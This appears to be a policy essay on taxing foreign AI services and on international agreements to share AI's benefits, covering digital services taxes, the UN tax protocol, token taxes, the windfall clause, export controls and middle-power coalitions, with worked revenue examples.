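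Trump may struggle to carry out his threat of 100 percent tariffs on countries that impose digital services taxes. More than a dozen countries already had these taxes when he made it, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). In February the Supreme Court had struck down his "reciprocal" tariffs, which relied on emergency powers. In July he announced an investigation of the European Union's trade practices, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The investigation could give new tariffs a firmer legal basis.

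EU countries have nevertheless agreed to try again for a common digital tax. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (Rudl, 2026) attributes this partly to Trump's political weakness. The draft law would tax companies' turnover from digital advertising and other covered services at 3 percent. It would apply to companies with at least 50 million euros of such turnover in the EU and more than 750 million worldwide (EconoTimes, *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*). Governments aim to negotiate the law in 2027. An EU-wide levy might raise up to 25 billion euros a year (Euronews, *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually*, 2026). But EU tax laws need every member's consent, and Ireland has promised to oppose this one (Euronews, *EU budget talks*, 2026).

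### The United Nations protocol

Developing countries have put more hope in a UN tax convention. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and plan three more sessions before the final texts go to the General Assembly in September 2027.

A draft protocol to the UN tax convention, published in July, would let a country tax payments for services even if the supplier has no office there. For automated digital services, the country could tax the payments as long as the users live there. The draft leaves the maximum tax rates blank and does not settle whether the protocol would override existing treaties. Without an override, the protocol would change little, because those treaties cover 81 percent of the world's services imports. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions want a guarantee that the protocols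 won't lock countries into the present system. A revised draft of the main convention, released on 16 November, left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*.

The United States has left the negotiations, so the protocol would not bind the country where most AI companies are resident. This also affects who pays the tax, because sellers that cannot subtract it from their tax bill at home are more likely to pass it on to customers. ICTD notes that most large service-exporting countries do not allow that subtraction for remote services unless a treaty requires it.

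India and the Philippines have a further reason to hesitate. A rule that lets them tax AI companies would also let other countries tax payments to Indian software firms and Filipino call centres. If Germany joined and withheld 5 percent of what German customers pay these firms, the firms would earn less or have to raise their prices while competing with AI.

### Token taxes

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose taxing AI companies a percentage of what they bill for tokens. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write, and AI companies usually bill software developers by the token.

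The cloud company that runs the model would calculate the tax, because the AI company has a reason to under-report. It would first try to verify the number of tokens from its own records. If that failed, it would apply a standard charge based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway does when taxing oil. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show outside auditors how its model produces text. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods do not work reliably yet, so for now the tax would depend on the audits, the most intrusive of the three. Google runs its models in its own data centres, so it would calculate its own tax.

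Much of this machinery may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because officials can check invoices, as they do for VAT. Counting tokens matters more for a fixed charge per token. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because a company can make its model more efficient and halve the operations needed for the same answer. But a percentage tax has a similar weakness, since it raises less per token when the price per token falls.

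The government of the country where the customer is billed would collect the token tax, wherever the model runs. An AI company could not avoid it by moving its computing to a low-tax country, and a country with no data centres would still receive revenue. This is the main reason Irwin and colleagues think the tax would reduce inequality between countries. VAT and digital services taxes also follow the customer, so they share this advantage.

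The proposal exempts AI that businesses buy for their own operations, including customer service chatbots, to avoid discouraging investment. This exemption excludes most of the labs' revenue from the tax. It also weakens one argument for the tax, that governments tax workers more heavily than the software that replaces them, because a bank replacing call agents with AI would not pay the tax.

Irwin and colleagues recognise that AI companies may pass the tax on to customers, and that in the worst case this would price out people who can barely afford AI. If a company passed on all of a 10 percent tax, a 20-dollar monthly subscription would cost 22 dollars. That would hold back adoption in poorer countries, where it is already low. Irwin and colleagues suggest waiting to start the tax until AI brings transformative growth or profits, but a country that is losing outsourcing jobs may need the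 money earlier.

The tax would also be easy to avoid. A company that runs an open model on its own chips is not billed for tokens, and neither is someone using a free chatbot funded by advertising. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to catch private use of open models, but no such register exists. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) raises the broader difficulty of defining which activities count as AI. One unclear case is a search engine that adds an AI summary to its results.

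### Replacing lost wage tax

Suppose the country that imports 1 billion dollars of AI services also loses 100,000 outsourcing jobs that each paid 7,000 dollars a year, taxed at 15 percent. The country loses 700 million dollars in wages, of which 105 million was tax. A 3 percent tax on the AI imports raises 30 million, leaving tax revenue 75 million lower than before.

A tax of 10.5 percent would close the gap if buyers did not cut back. If the seller passes on the whole tax and buyers respond, the rate has to be higher. With a price elasticity of demand ε, a rate t raises

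1,000 × t / (1 + t)^ε million dollars.

| Price elasticity | Rate that raises $105m | Fall in AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | none |
| 1 | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 22% |

The government would need less if the workers found other taxed jobs. If they all moved to jobs paying 3,000 dollars, it would lose 60 million dollars in wage tax, which a 6 percent rate would cover. But many would probably end up in untaxed informal work.

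If the seller passes on the tax, local businesses and households pay the 105 million. The tax brings in foreign money only to the extent that the seller accepts a lower price. Google and Amazon raised charges to British customers after Britain introduced its 2 percent digital services tax in 2020, which suggests that sellers pass on much of such a tax. An AI company might absorb more of it if local buyers could easily switch to a free model.

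Even the full 105 million dollars would replace only the government's loss, and the workers would still be without 595 million dollars of take-home pay. The tax would also fall on the wrong buyers. Foreign clients, such as the bank in Ohio, buy the AI that replaced the workers, so it is not among the country's imports. If that AI costs the clients 600 million dollars a year, a 10 percent tax on it would raise 60 million dollars, but the money would go to the governments where the clients are, not to the country that lost the jobs.

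### National levies and a pooled fund

An international fund could collect money where clients buy AI and send it where workers lose jobs. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized sales of about $108 billion. A 0.1 percent levy on those sales would raise about $108 million a year, enough to replace the hypothetical country's lost wage tax. To replace that revenue with its own tax on imports, the country would need a rate of at least 10 percent.

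The result depends on how the fund divides the money. If the fund paid by population and the country had 1 percent of the world's people, a 3 percent levy on the two labs would bring the country about 32 million dollars, almost the same as its own 3 percent tax would raise. The levy would have to be nearly 10 percent to bring it 105 million. A country of the same size that bought only 100 million dollars of AI would gain much more from pooling, because its own tax would raise just 3 million.

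Paying countries according to their losses would help outsourcing countries most, but someone would have to decide which losses AI caused, which is already hard in the Philippines. Governments would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

None of the taxes now under negotiation would pool revenue worldwide. Pillar One and the UN protocol would divide taxing rights among countries, and each government would keep what it collects. A UN advisory body proposed a Global Fund for AI in 2024, but the fund would rely on contributions rather than a tax. The EU's levy would come closest to pooling, since its revenue would go into the common budget and reduce the pressure on members' own contributions. None of that revenue would be set aside for countries that lose outsourcing work.

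American proposals would also keep the revenue in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund that technology companies would pay into. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, which makes such a fund easier to create than most AI regulation.

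## International agreements on AI and the sharing of its benefits

A country that cannot tax foreign AI companies may still have bargaining power, because other governments may want it to accept common rules on AI. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid can do harm far from where it was built. Researchers have therefore proposed agreements that would require safety tests, restrict dangerous models or slow the training of new ones. Many of these proposals would offer countries a share of AI's gains in return for joining.

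### What a country weighs

A country has reason to join such an agreement if

s + p × b > c,

where s is the value of the extra safety it gets by joining, b is the value of the benefits that others promise it, p is the chance that those benefits arrive, and c is what it gives up. If the agreement would work equally well without the country, s is close to zero, because the country enjoys the protection either way. It could then stay outside and leave the cost to others. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest solving this problem by giving benefits only to countries that join. Others would penalise those that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes a plan in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

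How much a country gives up by joining an AI agreement depends on the agreement's rules. Testing new models costs little, but a limit on the compute that companies may use for training could cost the United States much of the income its investors expect from AI. No other country could pay it enough to make up for that loss. The United States would probably sign only to make itself safer, partly by knowing that China faced the same limit. China would have to accept staying behind, but the limit would also stop the United States from pulling further ahead.

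South Korea would lose some of the chip orders behind its recent boom if countries agreed to limit AI training. But any limit would need Korean and Taiwanese help, since chips are easiest to count at the few factories that make them. Both could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed orders.

The Philippines might gain from slower AI even without compensation. Its outsourcing industry earns 40 billion dollars a year. If AI would otherwise cut that revenue by 10 percent every year, an agreement that delayed the decline by two years would raise the industry's earnings over five years from about 147 billion dollars to 178 billion. The gain could be far smaller, because a limit on training new models would leave existing ones in use, and these can already handle many routine calls. Indian software engineers might gain more time, since the best AI agents still fail at most freelance projects.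 Both countries would also wait longer for cheaper services at home, and the delay would help their workers only if other jobs appeared in the meantime.

A poor country with little AI gives up almost nothing by agreeing to limit frontier training, and its agreement adds little to anyone's safety. It has more to lose from a ban on open models. Kenya's PROMPTS service for expectant mothers, for example, depends on an open model. Poor countries also have a strong interest in safety because, as Dennis and colleagues note, misuse of AI could do more harm where governments have less money to respond.

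Because AI development is concentrated in a few countries, a limit on frontier training would at first need only a few signatures, but the governments that would have to sign have the most to lose. An agreement will need more countries later, since the best open models trail the closed ones by only months in some dangerous capabilities, and anyone with enough chips can run them. Governments that had gained little from AI would then have little reason to police its use on behalf of those that had gained most.

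There are four main proposals for spreading the benefits of AI among countries. Frontier countries could share benefits in exchange for safety rules, governments could leave the spread of AI to markets and open models, countries could be encouraged to build their own compute, or medium-sized powers could bargain together.

### What frontier countries could share

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into the resources used to build AI, access to finished models, and money. Money can include shares in AI companies, but these work differently enough to be listed separately.

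| Form | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash transfers or a global fund | Recipients can spend it on anything | Donors can stop paying |
| Model access | Lower prices in poor countries | The provider can block misuse | The provider can cut off access |
| Compute | Chips, or time in a data centre | Recipients can build their own models | Recipients could train dangerous models |
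| Equity | A public fund that owns AI shares | Pays most if AI companies profit most | Worth little if they fail |

Access to AI models is the easiest benefit to provide. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would buy or build AI systems and distribute them to people whom companies serve badly. Price is a barrier, since a 20-dollar monthly subscription costs 240 dollars a year, at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. The American government has given very little support for such purchases. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which lends to foreign buyers of American products, financed less than 8 million dollars of AI purchases in poorer countries between January 2020 and September 2023.

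Cheap access to AI would help a clinic in Kenya but would do little for a call agent in Manila who had lost her job to the same technology. Money or equity would help her more, and how a fund divides it matters as much as the total. One percent of Anthropic was worth about 17.5 billion dollars at the price on its first day of trading. That is about 2 dollars for each person on Earth, or about 9,300 dollars for each of the 1.89 million workers in Philippine outsourcing, which is more than a year's pay for an agent earning 30,000 pesos a month.

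Dennis and colleagues discuss an "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. It would act as a form of insurance, because its income would rise with AI profits and so probably with the disruption AI causes. However, Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest quarter, so for now such a fund would have to sell shares to make payments.

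An agreement that offered benefits in exchange for cooperation on safety would direct them to the countries whose cooperation matters most, and these are seldom the poorest. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they have anything to trade. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations while women elsewhere died in childbirth. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

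One of their arguments is based on human rights, and they concede that it most strongly supports helping people who lack essentials and loses its force once those needs are met. A Filipino agent who moves from a good job to a poor one might have a weak claim under this argument, although she has lost more to AI than a farmer who never used it. Their other arguments, including one based on the unfairness of the world economy, could apply to her.

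### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing money from AI would bind AI companies themselves. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits they make, and that they do so before they have a serious prospect of making them. The share donated would rise in brackets, like income tax, as a company's profit grew relative to the world's total output.

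| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of the profit.

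At today's profits the clause would raise almost nothing. A company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed 0.1 percent of world output, or roughly 120 billion dollars. If a single company earned the entire 520 billion dollars that Korea's chip companies expect this year, it would owe 4 billion, less than 1 percent of its profit and about a tenth of what Philippine outsourcing earns. A clause that only the labs signed would also leave out the chip companies, which make the largest profits now. The clause protects against a future of extreme profits, but would do little for workers who lose their jobs in the next few years.

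The cost is deliberately low to make signing easy. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a company with a 1 percent chance of reaching the profits in their example would give up about 650 million dollars in present value. They prefer taxes in principle but think a few companies are easier to persuade than a majority of voters. A company can also send its money across borders, whereas national tax revenue is usually spent in the country that collects it.

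The clause might also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies racing towards a breakthrough. If all of them have pledged part of their winnings, the prize is worth less to them and they have less reason to cut corners on safety. The effect is smaller the more a company values the causes that would receive the money. For example, a company that pledges half its winnings and values each donated dollar at 60 cents would value winning a dollar at 80 cents. If it valued donations as highly as its own profits, the pledge would not reduce its incentive to cut corners at all.

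### Promises and dangerous capabilities

A company can easily promise to share profits it is unlikely to make, but it will be more tempted to break that promise once the profits arrive. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, but Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025 it was planning to remove the cap to attract investors. Anthropic's legal form allows it to weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' interests but doesn't require it to give away profits at any level.

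Governments have a similar record, with only five of 31 rich donor countries meeting the United Nations target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid in 2023. Their promises are also harder to enforce than a company's contract, because no court can force the United States, for example, to keep sending money to the Philippines. In the formula for joining, this means a low p, the chance that a country receives what it was promised. If a country puts that chance at 30 percent, a promise of 10 billion dollars is worth 3 billion to it, and it will give up correspondingly less to join.

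Frontier countries could raise p by paying in advance. Shares already held by a fund outside the giver's control do not depend on anyone's later goodwill. The two sides could also exchange benefits for compliance in small steps, so that neither ever gains much by cheating. This gradual exchange works only while each side needs the other. If one country's AI became so powerful that the country no longer needed partners, it would lose little by ending its payments, and countries that foresaw this might refuse to sign.

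Sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities. Recipients could use powerful models, or the compute to train them, for surveillance, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving people access through a company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and refuse requests. They also warn that sharing technology could intensify a race by bringing a lagging country close enough to the leader to think it could win. Sharing money or equity is less risky, though a government could spend the money on chips.

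The protections that let a provider cut off a terrorist also let it cut off a government. A country that relied on a foreign model for its hospitals and tax office might have to accept unrelated demands to keep its access. Dennis and colleagues call this coercion, and the risk of it is the best argument for sharing money instead of access.

### Atoms for Peace

Governments have tried such an exchange before, with nuclear technology. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with the world, and the resulting American programme, Atoms for Peace, helped dozens of countries obtain research reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and check that countries did not divert material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them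 and to accept inspections. In return they received a right to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and most of those able to build a bomb have not done so. The benefits offered in return explain only part of this, since many also relied on American protection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes AI versions of the treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based on measurements of compute.

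The history of nuclear technology also supports both objections to sharing. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The nuclear powers promised more than half a century ago to negotiate towards disarmament, and they still have their weapons. Dennis and colleagues note that the inequality in the treaty has become more contentious over time.

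AI would be harder to share safely than nuclear technology in some ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a supplier can stop sending fuel, but anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them without limit. Remote access to a model is more like reactor fuel, because the supplier can end it, and inspectors could count chips. The nuclear experience is therefore a reason to share money, remote access and monitored compute, and to keep the parameters of the most dangerous models private.

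### Markets and open models

Benefit sharing may be unnecessary if AI spreads by itself, a possibility Dennis and colleagues take seriously. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2, an early open model, hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models has fallen steadily. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that medium-sized powers should compete on using frontier AI in their governments and economies, a race they can win.

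Open models also protect users from coercion, because no one can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* describes how Chinese laboratories have become the main publishers of open models and presents this as a form of statecraft. Researchers in Montreal made AfriqueQwen-14B by training a Chinese model further on 20 African languages.

Markets may not keep supplying open models. The World Bank found that the share of important new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. Open models also need data centres to run on, and companies from the major powers own most of them.

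Faster diffusion of AI also means faster losses for countries that export outsourced services. If diffusion is left to markets, nearly every country could get access to AI, and the Philippines could still lose its income from outsourcing exports.

### National compute

Some governments want to own the hardware that AI runs on. The best reason, given in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), is that a country with AI data centres on its territory is better placed to impose its own rules on AI. The paper finds that some countries host compute suited to training models, others host compute suited mainly to running them, and many have no public cloud compute for AI.

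India subsidises access to a public pool of about 18,000 AI chips for start-ups, researchers and universities, according to Brookings, and a South African centre shares its computers with researchers across southern Africa. India's pool could support a great deal of research, but smugglers alone have brought far more chips into China. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has set aside more than $40 billion for AI, an amount few countries could match.

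The World Bank thinks that countries that try to become completely self-sufficient in AI usually fail. They still import chips, and a foreign cloud company may have to obey its own government even when its data centre is in another country. Building the same things in every country also raises everyone's costs, because each country gives up the savings of a shared world market. The World Bank recommends a middle course, in which countries use several suppliers and open models and cooperate with like-minded countries.

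Countries competing for data centres can also give up the income that would justify hosting them. India has promised foreign cloud companies and data-centre operators a tax holiday until 2047. A host country keeps only a small part of what a data centre earns, and tax is one of the few ways to increase that share.

### Coalitions of middle powers

In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) fear that most countries will suffer AI's disruption and capture few of its benefits. They write about "middle powers" such as France, India and Britain, which have capable governments and sizeable economies but cannot build frontier AI alone and depend on Washington and Beijing for access to it. With or without access, these countries are exposed to job losses, cybercrime and military uses of AI, and they have little influence over how the technology develops.

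Countries that were late to adopt earlier technologies could buy a new machine and learn to make their own. A country can't stockpile AI in the same way, Winter-Levy and Leicht argue, because each use of a frontier model depends on someone else's servers, and a copy on a local server soon falls behind without updates. The leaders' advantage also grows, since better models attract more users, whose payments buy more compute.

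Britain, Malaysia and France illustrate three ways to secure access to AI. Britain has moved closer to the United States, Malaysia courts both the United States and China, and France is trying to build its own frontier companies. Each approach has a weakness. In December 2025 Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over food standards, so even a close ally can lose access. Courting both powers becomes harder if the world splits into blocs, and an underfunded national effort could produce models that no one wants to buy.

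Access alone won't give these countries influence, so Winter-Levy and Leicht also want them to control something that the great powers need. The strongest example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every advanced chip factory uses. South Korea and Japan could use their strength in robotics and manufacturing in the same way. India holds large amounts of data from its professional services. Licensing that data on its own terms could give India lasting influence, but the data would be worth little to it after a single sale. They think the best outcome is an alliance in which the United States and its partners depend on one another.

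The strength of this argument depends on how much better the best models are for ordinary work. If a year-old model is good enough for most offices, losing access to the best ones would matter mainly for defence and research. Winter-Levy and Leicht acknowledge this uncertainty. Their warning about job losses does not depend on it, because foreign clients can replace a country's workers with AI even if that country has excellent access to AI itself.

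Countries poorer than these middle powers have even less to bargain with. The World Bank finds that minerals rarely give them much bargaining power, because most lack the plants to process what they mine. Their data are also hard to use as leverage, because they are often split between separate agencies and dozens of languages. Yadav (2026), in *Global AI*, sees more potential in their users, because countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria have the largest and fastest-growing groups of people using frontier AI. He calls this leverage "substantial but largely unrealised". It is weaker than it might appear from the number of users, because many of them pay nothing.

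Nigeria's dispute with Meta shows how hard it is for a country to act alone. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a 220 million dollar fine against Meta for breaking consumer and data protection laws, and the company said it might leave the country. Such a threat can be less credible when countries act together. For example, a company that earns 30 million dollars a year in one country might well leave if it had to spend 50 million to adapt its AI to that country's safety rule. If ten similar countries adopted the same rule, the company would spend the same 50 million but would risk losing 300 million a year by leaving.

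Poorer countries seldom get to write international rules on AI. The World Bank cites a count showing that 118 countries took part in none of seven international AI initiatives outside the United Nations, while only seven countries, all of them rich, took part in every one. African governments have started to coordinate. In April 2025, 49 of them endorsed a non-binding joint declaration on AI in Kigali.

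### What governments have done

Governments have announced a great deal since 2025, but only the measures that the United States controls have clearly moved chips.

| Measure | Who takes part | What it moves |
|---|---|---|
| American chip export controls, since 2018 | The United States, with help from allies | Chips, by withholding them |
| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | The United States and its customers | Chips and models, for sale |
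| Pax Silica, 2025 | The United States and 14 other countries | Words, with offers of technology and investment |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 signatories | Words |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Words |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four other organisations | Words |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November 2026 | No signatories yet | Words |

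**Export controls** are the strongest tool any government has used. The United States requires companies to get its approval before selling advanced chips to certain buyers, and Japan and the Netherlands have helped by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. These controls help explain why China has so much less computing power than the United States. China responded by limiting exports of rare earths and the technology for processing them, but it has suspended several of these limits until November 2026. Export controls could also support an agreement that supplies chips to members who follow safety rules, but so far the United States has used them mainly to hold back China.

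Pax Silica comes closest to an exchange. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe it as trading access to American technology for help with the chip supply chain. According to the World Bank, the countries that signed tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade much more than it relies on them. They include South Korea, India and the Philippines. The initiative's stated aims include securing supply chains, protecting sensitive technology and exploring joint investment, but none concerns service exports. The Philippines has joined while American companies are building systems that could replace its call-centre agents and American politicians are trying to bring those jobs back to the United States.

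The World Bank compares such choices with those over genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. Countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify an international agreement on the crops' safety early, while those closer to the United States waited or stayed out. A powerful partner can have this influence without making a threat, because a government that sells much of its exports to one country knows that a dispute could reduce those sales.

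In February 2026, India became the first developing country to host one of the global AI summits. The summit's declaration gained 89 signatures but transferred no money or chips. The UN dialogue has a wider reach because it is designed to include developing countries, and Dennis and colleagues suggested it as a place to negotiate benefit sharing. However, it is a forum for discussion and cannot make anyone pay.

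The Paris Call has far fewer members. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for AI that is "widely available to all". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the companies promised to have ways to shut their systems down, but that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, India, the Philippines and Kenya did not sign.

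Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. That deadline falls about two months after the General Assembly is due to receive the UN tax convention. Countries that lose outsourcing work could support the safety framework in return for the right to tax AI services. But the United States, which has the most to offer in such a trade, has left the tax talks.
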